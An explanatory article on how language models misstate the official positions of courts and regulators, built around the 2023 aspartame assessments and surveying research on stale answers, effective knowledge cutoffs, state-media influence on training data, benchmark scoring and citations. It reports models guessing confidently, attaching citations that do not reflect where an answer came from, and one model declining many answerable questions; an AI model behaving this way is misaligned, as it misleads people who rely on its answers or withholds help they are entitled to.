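# How language models misrepresent the official positions of institutions, and how to detect it

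## What an official position is and how a summary can get it wrong

Courts, regulators, international organizations and professional bodies state their positions in documents such as judgments, regulations, safety assessments and clinical guidelines. People who need to know these positions have long relied on summaries by journalists, lawyers and librarians. Many now ask a language model, a computer program trained on large amounts of text to produce answers in ordinary prose. If its summary is wrong, a firm may label a product by a rule that no longer applies, or a lawyer may cite a dissenting judge's view as law.

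An official position is what a body has formally adopted. Five features define it: the issuing body (the specific court, committee or organ that adopted the text), the instrument (the type of text and its legal effect), the date, the status (whether the text is in force, amended, replaced or withdrawn on a given day) and the stated strength (how firmly and broadly the body committed itself). A summary that gets any of these wrong misreports the position, even if the rest is accurate.

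### The features in practice

The body that issues a document is often only one part of the institution named on the cover. For example, the administrative office of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), called the Registry, prepared the ICJ's *Handbook* (2019) and takes sole responsibility for it. According to the foreword, the handbook does not commit the Court, and only the texts of the decisions are authoritative. A sentence from the handbook is therefore the Registry's, even where it describes the case law correctly. Similar names can cause a simpler mistake. The foreword includes a warning against confusing the ICJ, which settles disputes between states, with the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals and also sits in The Hague.

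Courts also publish the views of judges who disagreed. In 2010 the ICJ answered a question from the UN General Assembly about Kosovo's declaration of independence. Judge Leonid Skotnikov thought the Court should have declined to answer, and the *Dissenting opinion of Judge Skotnikov* opens with the words "The Court, in my view, should have used its discretion to refrain". Judge Kenneth Keith began a separate opinion in almost the same words. Such a passage appears on the Court's website and discusses the Court's powers, so without the heading, only the words "in my view" show that it is one judge's opinion.

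Whether an official position is binding depends on the type of document that states it. In a speech, a President of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) described the Court's judgments in disputes between states as binding decisions, final for the parties. According to the ICJ's information department, a UN organ that requests an advisory opinion is free to act on it or not, except in a few cases where a treaty makes the opinion binding. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (available on EUR-Lex), a regulation binds in full and applies directly in every member state. A directive binds each state it addresses to achieve a result but lets the state choose the method, and a decision that names its addressees binds only them. Recommendations and opinions are not binding. Because "decision" is a technical term in EU law, a summary that calls a recommendation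 a decision misstates its legal effect.

Lawyers distinguish a judgment's holding, the ruling on the point the court had to decide, from remarks the court made in passing. In common-law systems, only the holding can bind later courts. Both appear in the same judgment, so a summary can name the court, case and date correctly and still present a passing remark as the law.

Date and status need some care because an old official text remains correct for the period it covered. Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Present and Time Past* that an amendment is itself an official text that states what it replaces and from when. If a customs notice changes a duty rate from a stated day, the old rate is still the right answer to a question about a shipment that arrived the week before.

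### Aspartame, July 2023

On 14 July 2023, two bodies linked to the World Health Organization (WHO) announced findings on aspartame, a sweetener used in diet drinks and many other products. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified it as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" (Group 2B). The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which WHO runs with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, reaffirmed an acceptable daily intake of 0–40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. This is an estimate of how much a person can consume every day over a lifetime without appreciable risk.

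IARC and JECFA asked different questions, as they explain in their joint press release, *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023), so their findings can look contradictory. IARC identifies hazards, which means it asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, by any kind of exposure. JECFA assesses risk, which is how probable a given harm is at the amounts people actually eat and drink.

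The details come from the press release and from longer documents. The main ones are JECFA's *Summary and Conclusions* (2023); IARC and JECFA's joint question-and-answer paper, *Summary of findings of the evaluation of aspartame*; and the full monographs, IARC's *Aspartame, Methyleugenol, and Isoeugenol* (2024) and JECFA's *Safety evaluation of certain food additives* (2024).

| Feature | IARC | JECFA |
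|---|---|---|
| Issuing body | A working group of 25 independent experts from 12 countries | The committee's 96th meeting: 13 members and 13 other experts |
| Instrument | A hazard classification, with no recommendation on regulation | A risk assessment, as scientific advice to FAO, WHO, their member states and the food-standards body Codex Alimentarius |
| Date | Met 6–13 June 2023; announced 14 July 2023; aspartame monograph online 29 April 2024 | Met 27 June–6 July 2023; announced 14 July 2023; full monograph 2024 |
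| Status | IARC's first evaluation of aspartame | Reaffirms a limit from the committee's 25th meeting (1981 report) |
| Stated strength | "Limited evidence" in humans, for one type of liver cancer | Evidence of a link with cancer in humans "not convincing"; "no reason" to change the limit |

Neither column is headed "WHO" because neither monograph necessarily represents WHO's position. IARC is WHO's specialized cancer agency, but it has its own governing council and its own rules for evaluating evidence. According to its monograph, the working group alone is responsible for the views in it. JECFA's monograph carries a notice that its contents do not necessarily represent the decisions or policies of WHO or FAO.

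The "limited" rating is based on three studies of people who drank artificially sweetened beverages. All three found some association with liver cancer, but the working group could not rule out chance, bias or confounding. A minority of the group rated the animal evidence more highly and favoured the stronger Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic", but this was never IARC's position.

Rats in a two-year study showed no adverse effect at 4,000 milligrams per kilogram a day, the highest dose tested. JECFA divided that dose by a safety factor of 100 to set its limit of 40 milligrams per kilogram a day. For a 70-kilogram adult, the limit is 2,800 milligrams a day, or roughly 9 to 14 cans of diet drink at 200 to 300 milligrams a can. JECFA estimated high consumption at up to 12 milligrams per kilogram a day for adults and 20 for children. Because both figures are well under the limit, it concluded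 that dietary exposure "does not pose a health concern".

The primary documents behind these claims do not quite agree with one another. In the IARC and JECFA press release, the committee found "no sufficient reason" to change the limit. In JECFA's own summary, it found "no reason", which is firmer. On cancer in animals, the committee concluded in the IARC and JECFA question-and-answer paper that "it is not possible to establish a link", but in its summary it concluded that there was "no concern". "No concern" is a reassurance, which goes further than reporting a failure to show harm.

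The documents also disagree about JECFA's earlier evaluations of aspartame. The press release describes the 2023 evaluation as the third, and the question-and-answer paper dates the previous one to 2016. JECFA's monograph lists six previous meetings, all decades earlier. The 2016 date probably refers to a revision of the purity specifications. Anyone checking a summary must therefore first decide which text is authoritative. JECFA's summary says that its release "does not constitute formal publication", which suggests that the later report and monograph are the authoritative texts.

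In September 2026 a third body, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), re-evaluated a related sweetener, the salt of aspartame-acesulfame, and found that the existing European limit for aspartame, also 40 milligrams per kilogram, was still valid for assessing it. Microsoft's Copilot, a language-model assistant, drafted the plain-language version, EFSA's *PLS*, from the full opinion, and EFSA's scientific staff reviewed the draft. EFSA takes editorial responsibility for the *PLS* but describes it as a simplified communication, so the full opinion remains the text to check against.

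### Five ways to get it wrong

Each of the following one-sentence summaries of the aspartame record is false, and each shows a different type of error.

A stale answer reports a replaced or withdrawn position as the current one. An example is the claim that JECFA's acceptable daily intake for aspartame is conditional on validation of the toxicology studies. JECFA attached that condition at its 24th meeting but confirmed the limit at its 25th, more than forty years ago.

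The sentence *WHO experts found that aspartame is possibly carcinogenic above 40 milligrams per kilogram a day* conflates the positions of two bodies, IARC and JECFA, into one that neither holds. IARC set no threshold, and JECFA did not find that cancer begins above its limit. Conflation can also produce false reassurance. ProPakistani's *WHO and FAO reaffirm safety of aspartame in food and beverages* (2023) says that IARC and JECFA "have once again concluded" that aspartame is safe, but IARC had not concluded this and had never evaluated aspartame before.

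"JECFA classified aspartame as possibly carcinogenic to humans" is a misattribution, because IARC made that classification. A milder and very common misattribution credits a committee's work to its parent organization. *Media statement on aspartame* (2023), from FSANZ, the food regulator for Australia and New Zealand, opens by saying that WHO reaffirmed the acceptable daily intake, though two sentences later it credits the assessment to JECFA. Quotes from interested parties can also lead to misattribution. Ingredients Network's *JECFA expert committee reconfirms aspartame* quotes a sweetener trade association, the ISA, on what IARC "would be the first to say" about eating kimchi. This is the ISA's guess at IARC's view, but a careless summary could easily present it as IARC's statement.

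Certainty inflation is reporting a position as firmer or broader than its text, and it can exaggerate either danger or safety. IARC found limited evidence that aspartame might cause liver cancer, so a summary that says IARC found that it does is inflated. EFSA concluded in September 2026 that aspartame poses no safety concern "at current levels of exposure". The headline of an AFP report in Estado de Minas, *Aspartame não traz riscos para a saúde, segundo agência da UE* (2026), translates as "Aspartame poses no health risks, according to EU agency". It omits the condition about exposure, on which a risk assessment depends.

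The claim "IARC recommended warning labels on drinks that contain aspartame" is a fabrication, since no such recommendation exists. IARC notes in its monographs that they make no recommendations for regulation or legislation. Real cases can fall between fabrication and confusing one type of official instrument with another. For example, Bambridge-Sutton (2026), in *EFSA approves sweetener aspartame-acesulfame salt*, reported an approval, but EFSA had carried out a safety re-evaluation of a sweetener that had been legal in the EU since before 2009.

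These published errors also affect language models, because a model that finds the ProPakistani article and summarizes it accurately will repeat the conflation.

### Where a model's answer comes from

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the model goes through an enormous collection of text, predicting each next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers. Whatever the model can recall from its weights without looking anything up is its parametric knowledge. Training leaves traces of JECFA's summary in the weights but does not store it as a document with an author and a date, so the model may retain a number and lose the name of the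 committee.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends. A model with a cutoff in May 2023 could only have learned that IARC had never evaluated aspartame, which was true that month but false by the middle of June. People often use models long after their cutoff. In an experiment in *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026), the model's instructions give a cutoff of December 2023 and a current date of 26 July 2024, almost seven months later.

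Retrieval is the usual way to fill such a gap. A search component fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers, so even the May 2023 model could report the July classification. But the search may still fetch an outdated version. As Sobhani and colleagues note, retrieval matches documents by meaning, not by date, and a replaced rule usually covers the same subject as its replacement in nearly the same words.

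Systems with retrieval often attach citations, and van Dort and Heuss distinguish between correct and faithful ones. A citation is correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the model actually used the source to produce the claim. Suppose that a model generates "0–40 milligrams" from its weights and then adds a link to JECFA's summary, which contains that figure. The citation is correct but unfaithful. This misleads nobody today, but if JECFA lowered the limit next year, the model could put the old figure next to a link to the new document in the same way. A reader can check correctness by opening the link but can't determine faithfulness from the output, since the model can produce identical text whether the figure came from the source or from its weights.

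Opening the link may not expose the other errors either, because each wrong sentence closely resembles something an institution did write. Both halves of the conflated sentence about aspartame are in the joint press release, under one heading, and a reader who searches it for "possibly carcinogenic" and "40 mg/kg" will find both. The misattributed sentence differs from a true one by a single acronym. The inflated one has the right agency, substance and bodily organ, and the stale one was accurate when JECFA first took the position. Even the invented recommendation is similar to ones that health agencies do issue. To catch any of these errors, a reader has to compare who did what, when and with what reservations, which is slow and requires knowing that there are two committees. A citation may make that work seem unnecessary. Van Dort and Heuss point to earlier research in which even misleading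 explanations raised people's trust in AI answers.

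## How training and generation produce these errors

A language model can misreport an institution's position even if every document it learned from was accurate. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on text with no false statements, and the models still combined true statements into false ones.

Researchers have proposed at least five causes, some better supported than others. Most of the experiments used simple facts, such as a country's leader or capital, so applying even the solid results to judgments, regulations or safety limits is an inference.

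### Old versions outnumber new ones

After an institution adopts a position, other people repeat it for years, and most of those repetitions stay online when the institution replaces the position. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's training text includes 900 documents that repeat the old position and 60 that state the new one. If the model recalled each position in proportion to its frequency, it would give the old one about 94% of the time, even if all 900 documents were correct when written.

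Frequency also affects recall in real models, though they do not recall facts in exact proportion to their counts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that its measure of a fact's frequency in the training text correlated strongly with whether the model recalled it. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect directly, using pairs of prompts that shared most of their words but had different answers. In one of their illustrations, "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". They made one member of each pair more common than the other, by ratios from 2:1 to 100:1, and measured how often the rarer prompt drew the more common answer. This error rate, taken relative to how reliably the model recalled the more common fact, rose with the logarithm of the ratio, so each doubling of the imbalance added about the same amount of error.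 The toy example's ratio of 15:1 is well inside the range they tested.

Experiments have shown that imbalance alone can cause errors, but we can still only infer that it causes stale answers about official positions. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models handle newer clinical guidelines less well because fewer texts cite them, but it does not test this explanation.

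Frequency also makes a model's stated knowledge cutoff misleading. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that a model's predictions fit best. The study measured the probability each model assigned to the text of monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. RedPajamas, an open model, had a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in its training data, but its predictions best fit the versions from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training data were versions from before 2023.

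Cheng and colleagues traced the gap to two faults in how developers assemble training text. A web crawl released in 2023 contains many pages that are years old. Filters meant to remove duplicates also miss near-copies, such as two versions of an article that differ only in their footnote numbers. One comparison comes close to an experiment on how repeated text affects the cutoff. The developers of the Pile dataset deliberately included the March 2020 Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it had an effective cutoff of March 2020. When the developers of Pythia, one of these models, trained it on a version without the repeats, its effective cutoff moved earlier.

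These models are now old, as is Llama 2, which had a 2022 cutoff but mostly answered from earlier knowledge, for instance from 2019, according to *Set the Clock* (2024). *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested later models with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which the quality of the answers dropped abruptly. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came in September 2023, although OpenAI had declared a mid-2024 cutoff and the model gave September 2021 when asked. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which had a declared cutoff of January 2025, showed two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, with middling answers in between. Pęzik and colleagues think separate phases of training may explain the two drops, but they had no access to the training data.

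Not every model shows this gap. The drop for xAI's Grok-4 came in late 2024, close to its declared cutoff of November 2024. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a model can also contain information from up to a few months after its stated cutoff. A stated cutoff is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned an earlier ruling or that it hasn't learned a later one.

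Pęzik and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for intervention. The EU had adopted that value as its limit in February 2024, a few months after the model's likely cutoff of October 2023. The model based its answer on older, less protective US standards and gave no sign that they might be out of date. If the question named no country, though, the model also lacked information about which jurisdiction's limit applied.

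### Other people write most of the text about an institution

A committee such as JECFA publishes a summary and a monograph, while newspapers, trade associations and campaigners publish far more text about the same decision. A model learns from all of it. The best evidence that those who supply text can shape a model's answers about institutions is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of government control of the news.

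CulturaX is an open collection of web text that developers use to train language models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest repeated the state's wording without attributing it, so a model could learn a statement without learning who made it.

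AI companies do not disclose their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested commercial models for indirect signs that the data included state-coordinated media. They gave each model the first ten words of phrases typical of such media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, so their training data probably included those phrases.

To test whether such text changes answers, the researchers further trained copies of Llama 2 13b, which had little Chinese in its original training data. They trained each copy on one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or ordinary web pages. The researchers then asked each version 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and had GPT-4o judge which answers were more favourable to the government. After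 training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The other two sets also raised the figure, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

This experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not how large the effect is in commercial products. The scripted articles came at the end of training, when documents tend to influence a model more. The researchers also used a cheaper training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights, and they do not know how closely their setup resembles what companies do.

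In the cross-country audit, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They put the same political questions to four commercial models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, in English and in the national language. Compared with the English answers, the national-language answers were more favourable to the government in countries with less press freedom than in countries with more. The audit cannot isolate a cause, because countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, and it relied on language models to judge the answers. In a smaller test on China, human judges rated GPT-3.5's Chinese-language answer as the more favourable one 75% of the time for questions about China and 53% of the time for other questions. The commercial models in these audits are old, but the researchers repeated both audits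 on the newest models at the time of publication and got similar results.

The main limit of Waight and colleagues' work for official positions is that they measured how favourable the answers were, and a favourable answer can still report a law correctly. We can only infer from their work that a court's critics or a regulator's press coverage can distort a model's account of a ruling. They also looked briefly at public health bodies, using vaccine schedules from more than 59 countries, and concluded that institutions other than state media can influence models too. They expect the influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of text, repeats its key phrases consistently, and works in a language that is scarce in the training data and mostly confined to one country. Many regulators repeat their wording very consistently, but those that publish in English compete with everyone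 else who writes about them in English.

### The links between a claim, its author and its date are weak

To report an official position correctly, a model has to recall what the position was, which institution held it, and when. Experiments on models' internal workings suggest that a model can recall some of these and get others wrong.

The clearest evidence on dates comes from *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026). Hossain, Saha and colleagues collected 8,746 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which one person succeeded another in a post, such as head of government or chief executive. They asked four open models who held the post, with and without a date in the question. When the question had no date, the models rated the former holder as the more probable answer in just over half of the cases.

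This may often have been because the model had never learned the newer name well enough to produce it. Hossain and colleagues therefore excluded every case in which the model gave the newer name too low a probability even with a date in the question. In 4% to 10% of the remaining cases, depending on the model, the newer name was favored only when the question included a date. The model had learned both names but favored the older one by default. In these cases, adding a short date prefix to the question recovered the newer name 61% to 81% of the time.

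The researchers also used activation patching, which copies a model's internal values from one run into another to see what changes. Copying the values at a single layer from the run with a date into the run without one switched the answer in 72% to 85% of these cases. This is experimental evidence that some stale answers come from competition between two stored facts. Hossain and colleagues suspect that the older fact wins because it appeared more often in training, but they tested this only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families. Adding a date to a question is an easy precaution, but it cannot help if the model never learned the new position.

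Developers normally shuffle training text, which may further weaken the link to dates. According to *Fresh in memory* (2025), a model's internal values reflect how recently in training it encountered a piece of data. This would be a useful guide to the data's age if the training text were in date order. In *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026), small models trained in date order needed 44% to 52% fewer steps to learn updated facts than models trained on shuffled text. Whether the same holds for large models is unknown.

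Fine-tuning, the further training that developers give a model after its initial training, can make the model less accurate on facts it already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught a model thousands of new facts, and its accuracy on facts it had already known fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. There was no such fall when they trained it only on facts it already knew.

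To find the cause, they taught models that invented places were in real countries. Some of the places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model could start to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. The damage grew with the similarity between the invented names and real ones, as these results for 10,000 new facts show:

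| Invented name | Internal similarity to real cities (maximum 1) | Accuracy lost on known facts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| City-like, two parts replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| City-like, one part replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Fully city-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. Each subject has a key, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and training links the key to an answer. When the model learns a new fact, the score of each possible answer for an older subject changes by roughly

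change in score = learning rate × push towards that answer × overlap between the two keys.

If the keys do not overlap, the old fact is safe. If they overlap a lot, the score of "Greece" as an answer for Milan rises, and once it passes the score of "Italy", the model gets Milan wrong. The formula predicts which facts are most at risk, but not how many the model will lose. Penalizing changes in the model's existing answers while it learned the new facts reduced the damage from about 15 points to 2.

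The International Court of Justice and the International Criminal Court have similar names, sit in the same city and appear in similar sentences. Training a model on one could plausibly disturb what it has stored about the other, but Kaplan and colleagues tested only small models and, in this part of their work, only cities. Zhang and colleagues found a related effect in their synthetic data, where errors became more common as the distinguishing part of a prompt became shorter relative to the part it shared with others. Prompts about committees of the same organization may fit this pattern, since the committees' names often differ by a single word.

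Models may also confuse little-known institutions with better-known ones. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), about 40% to 70% of the models' wrong answers named something more popular than the correct answer. The study did not cover institutions' statements, but this result fits the common error of crediting WHO with JECFA's work. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), models asked for citations merged details of similar, highly cited papers into nonexistent references. The paper attributes this to overlapping memories, but calls the explanation an analogy, not a proof.

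However, some evidence suggests that models do not completely confuse entities with ambiguous names. The five models in *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) separated people and places with such names better than simpler methods did, but the test could detect confusion between two entities only if both were in the test data.

### Guessing earns marks

A model that has not retained who made a statement could answer "I don't know." Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that current training and testing discourage this answer.

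Their argument starts with the initial training. To avoid producing false statements, a model must be able to tell them from true ones. Some facts follow no pattern, such as which judges added a separate opinion to a little-known judgment. If the model can't tell from its training text which list of names is right, it will sometimes produce a plausible wrong one. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already given a related theoretical argument that models which predict text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions.

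The second part of the argument is that these errors persist through later training because of how models are scored. Developers compare and improve their models using benchmarks, and most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". On these benchmarks, a guess can raise a model's score but cannot lower it.

A worked example shows how much depends on the grading. Suppose that a model has to name the body behind a statement and can either give its best guess or abstain, which always scores zero. Its expected score from guessing is:

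| Chance that the guess is right | Wrong answer scores 0 | Wrong answer scores −1 | Wrong answer scores −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing gives a better expected score than abstaining, even when the guess has only a 30% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses *c* points, guessing improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks to penalize wrong answers in this way, because they expect additional hallucination tests to have little effect while the main rankings still reward guesses.

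The arithmetic is certain, but the claim that benchmark scoring explains how today's models behave is an inference. Refusal rates give it some indirect support, since models differ greatly in how often they abstain. Pęzik and colleagues told every model to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. On events after its last drop in accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions, and GPT-OSS-120B declined 32%. Claude Sonnet 4's caution also led it to decline 29% of the questions from the period its knowledge covered best.

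The experiments by Kaplan and colleagues count against guessing as a complete explanation. Their training rewarded the model for answering every question, whether the invented place had a city-like name or a random code. If the model had only learned to guess, both kinds of name should have reduced its accuracy by similar amounts. With a million new facts, city-like names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 percentage points, while random codes lowered it by at most 4. This result concerns errors that arise in fine-tuning, so it does not refute the argument about benchmarks, but better grading would not restore knowledge damaged by learning new facts.

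A more serious objection is that penalties work only if the model has some indication that it may be wrong. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), errors that come from a strong association look much like correct recall in the model's internal states. In Llama 3 8B, these errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. A model that strongly associates aspartame with WHO could therefore confidently misattribute a statement about aspartame to WHO.

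Stale answers raise the same difficulty, because a model can evidently be just as confident about a replaced rule as about a current one. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could tell which facts had changed since a model's cutoff. They scored each method by how often it ranked a changed fact above an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Existing methods based on a model's uncertainty, consistency or apparent correctness scored 0.49 to 0.56.

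Elbadry and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal values, and it scored 0.80 to 0.93. In a simulation where a system could check only 20% of its answers, the classifier found 63% of the stale facts, against 45% for a standard measure of uncertainty. The classifier might partly be recognizing the kinds of post that change hands often, though a baseline built on how often facts change found only 49%. A similar classifier by Hossain and colleagues did much worse, scoring 0.47 to 0.66, but they were looking only for cases in which a model had stored the newer fact and still preferred the older one. Models thus seem to hold some usable information about which of their facts are out of date, and ordinary confidence scores do not capture it.

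### A citation may not show where the answer came from

Even when retrieval gives a model the right document, the model may still answer from memory. Researchers test this by giving a model a false statement, for example that the capital of Poland is London, and then asking for the capital. Earlier experiments found that models were more likely to stick to the memorized answer when the country appeared often in their training text. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) repeated the tests on more models and found that this effect varies between them, and that rephrasing the question can change how much a model relies on memory. A model could therefore repeat an institution's well-known older position even when given an official document with the newer one, and it is hard to predict when this will happen.

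A model that answers from memory may still add a citation. van Dort and Heuss investigated what triggers these citations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked short factual questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They instructed the model to cite the document only if it had used it. They then compared the model's scores for two tokens that could come right after the answer, an opening square bracket, which would begin a citation, and a full stop, which would end the sentence.

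They then used activation patching to find the parts of the model that controlled this choice. They copied each part's values from one run into the other and measured how much of the difference between the runs this reproduced. Many parts contributed. Disrupting one part could remove more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring one part usually brought back only 10% to 30%. Several conditions apparently have to hold before the model cites.

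One of those conditions was a shallow match, detected in the model's early layers, between a name in the question, such as "Uganda", and the same name in the document. The question had the same wording in both runs, but changing the internal values at that one word could restore or break the citation. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. One would expect them to matter more if the model cited documents because it had taken its answers from them.

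Van Dort and Heuss checked their findings by turning the relevant parts of the model up or down. When they amplified the parts that promoted citing by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, and its answers hardly changed. When they reduced the parts that citing depended on by 40%, 9 of 13 unwarranted citations disappeared, with a slight loss of accuracy. The citations changed while the answers stayed almost the same, which suggests that citing and answering are at least partly separate processes.

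The same adjustments helped much less with harder questions that required several documents. Out of 6,808 such questions, the unmodified model gave a correct answer with exactly the right citations only 4 times. The best setting raised this to 124, still under 2%.

The experiment shows that matching names influence whether this model cites a document. It does not show that the model recalls its answer first and attaches the source afterwards, because van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced the answer. They also studied a single small model, mostly with one document at a time. If larger systems work similarly, a model asked about aspartame might cite a document because it mentions aspartame, even if the document came from IARC and the model had recalled the figure from something JECFA wrote.

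## Tests with positions that have since changed

When an institution replaces a position, researchers can test a model for outdated answers by asking a question that the old and new texts answer differently. The model's answer shows which version it followed. Researchers have run such tests on clinical guidelines, statutes, customs rules and corrections to EU law. Some tests required the model to answer from memory, while others gave it documents or a search tool.

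### Clinical guidelines from memory

In May 2026, Guan and colleagues published TempoMed-Bench, a test built from successive versions of clinical guidelines. They started with about 23,000 papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. They used a language model to identify which papers were guidelines and link each one to earlier versions by the same organization on the same topic. This produced 3,411 guideline histories, many with only one earlier version.

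Where the archive held the full text of both versions, a model looked for recommendations that had changed, and a second model checked each change. The 721 changes that passed became multiple-choice questions. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible recommendations that appeared in neither version, and "I don't know". The researchers asked every question with the options in three different orders, because models tend to favour options in certain places in a list.

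| Model | Current (%) | Outdated (%) | Neither version (%) | "I don't know" (%) | Outdated, as a share of answers that matched either version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6 | 23.8 | 16.1 | 0.5 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 5.6 | 32 |

The rest of the answers were invalid. When GPT-5 chose a wrong recommendation, it chose the outdated one about five times as often as the two invented ones combined. Its typical mistake would therefore be hard for a reader to spot, because a professional society had once made that recommendation. GPT-4o gave less than half as many outdated answers as GPT-4.1, mainly because it declined to answer more than a third of the questions. It also gave far fewer correct answers.

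Guan and colleagues found that accuracy fell in a roughly straight line as the guidelines became more recent, starting years before the knowledge cutoff. If the cutoff were the only problem, one would expect accuracy to stay steady up to that date and then drop sharply.

A follow-up test changed only the year in each question to ask what the older guideline had recommended, which made the outdated option the correct one. Depending on the model, accuracy on these historical questions was 25% to 54% of accuracy on the current ones. In a run that also tested search tools, GPT-5 without tools scored 79.7% on current questions and 37.7% on historical ones, and GPT-4.1 scored 78.1% and 27.4%. A model that ignored the year would have picked the older recommendation about as often as it did in the original test, or roughly 15% to 17% of the time. The year evidently had some effect on these two models,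 but they still got most of the historical questions wrong.

A further experiment tested whether models could identify when a recommendation had changed. The researchers showed a model the old and new recommendations and asked, for every year from 2000 to 2026, whether it agreed with each according to the latest guideline as of that year. To answer correctly, a model had to switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year of the update. GPT-5 did so in under 4% of cases, GPT-4.1 in under 2%, and the three smaller models never did. In most cases GPT-5's answers changed irregularly from year to year. All five models failed in almost every case, though the exact rates are uncertain because the percentages suggest a sample of only 55 histories.

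### Why the newest and the oldest versions both suffer

A model's answers can be outdated for a new guideline and too recent for an old one. These results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The gradual decline comes from comparing guidelines on different topics, some last updated long ago and others recently. The weak historical recall comes from comparing two versions of the same guideline.

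Suppose a society issued a guideline in 2012 and revised it in 2018 and 2025. By the time a developer collects training text, thousands of papers, textbooks and web pages may repeat the 2018 recommendation, while few repeat the 2025 one. The training text also includes the 2012 recommendation, but most pages that repeat it present it as good practice without mentioning the year. A model trained on this text would tend to give the 2018 recommendation whichever year it was asked about, so its answers would be out of date for 2025 and anachronistic for 2012.

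This explanation fits the evidence on repetition and on weak links between claims and dates, but no one has tested it on these guidelines. Guan and colleagues also suggest that training may cause models to forget older guidelines. A model's memory is probably most reliable for positions that are still current and old enough to have been widely repeated.

### Giving the model the new text

Giving the model the current document is the obvious remedy for an outdated answer. Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, tried this with GPT-4 in April 2024, days after WHO replaced its 2015 guidelines on chronic hepatitis B. They invented five patients whose recommended treatment differed between the two versions. One was a 36-year-old man with raised liver enzymes and 3,000 international units of viral DNA per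 millilitre of blood. The 2015 guidelines set the treatment threshold at 20,000 units, and the 2024 guidelines lowered it to 2,000, so only the new version recommended treating him.

GPT-4 answered each of five cases twice, once from memory and once with the complete 2024 guidelines attached. Seven physicians then judged whether each answer agreed with those guidelines. The share of judgments that found agreement rose from 51% without the guidelines to 91% with them. Each percentage is based on 35 judgments of only five answers, and the physicians agreed with one another only moderately. GPT-4 is also long out of date. The study is still a useful early demonstration that a model can follow a new official text that contradicts what it learned in training.

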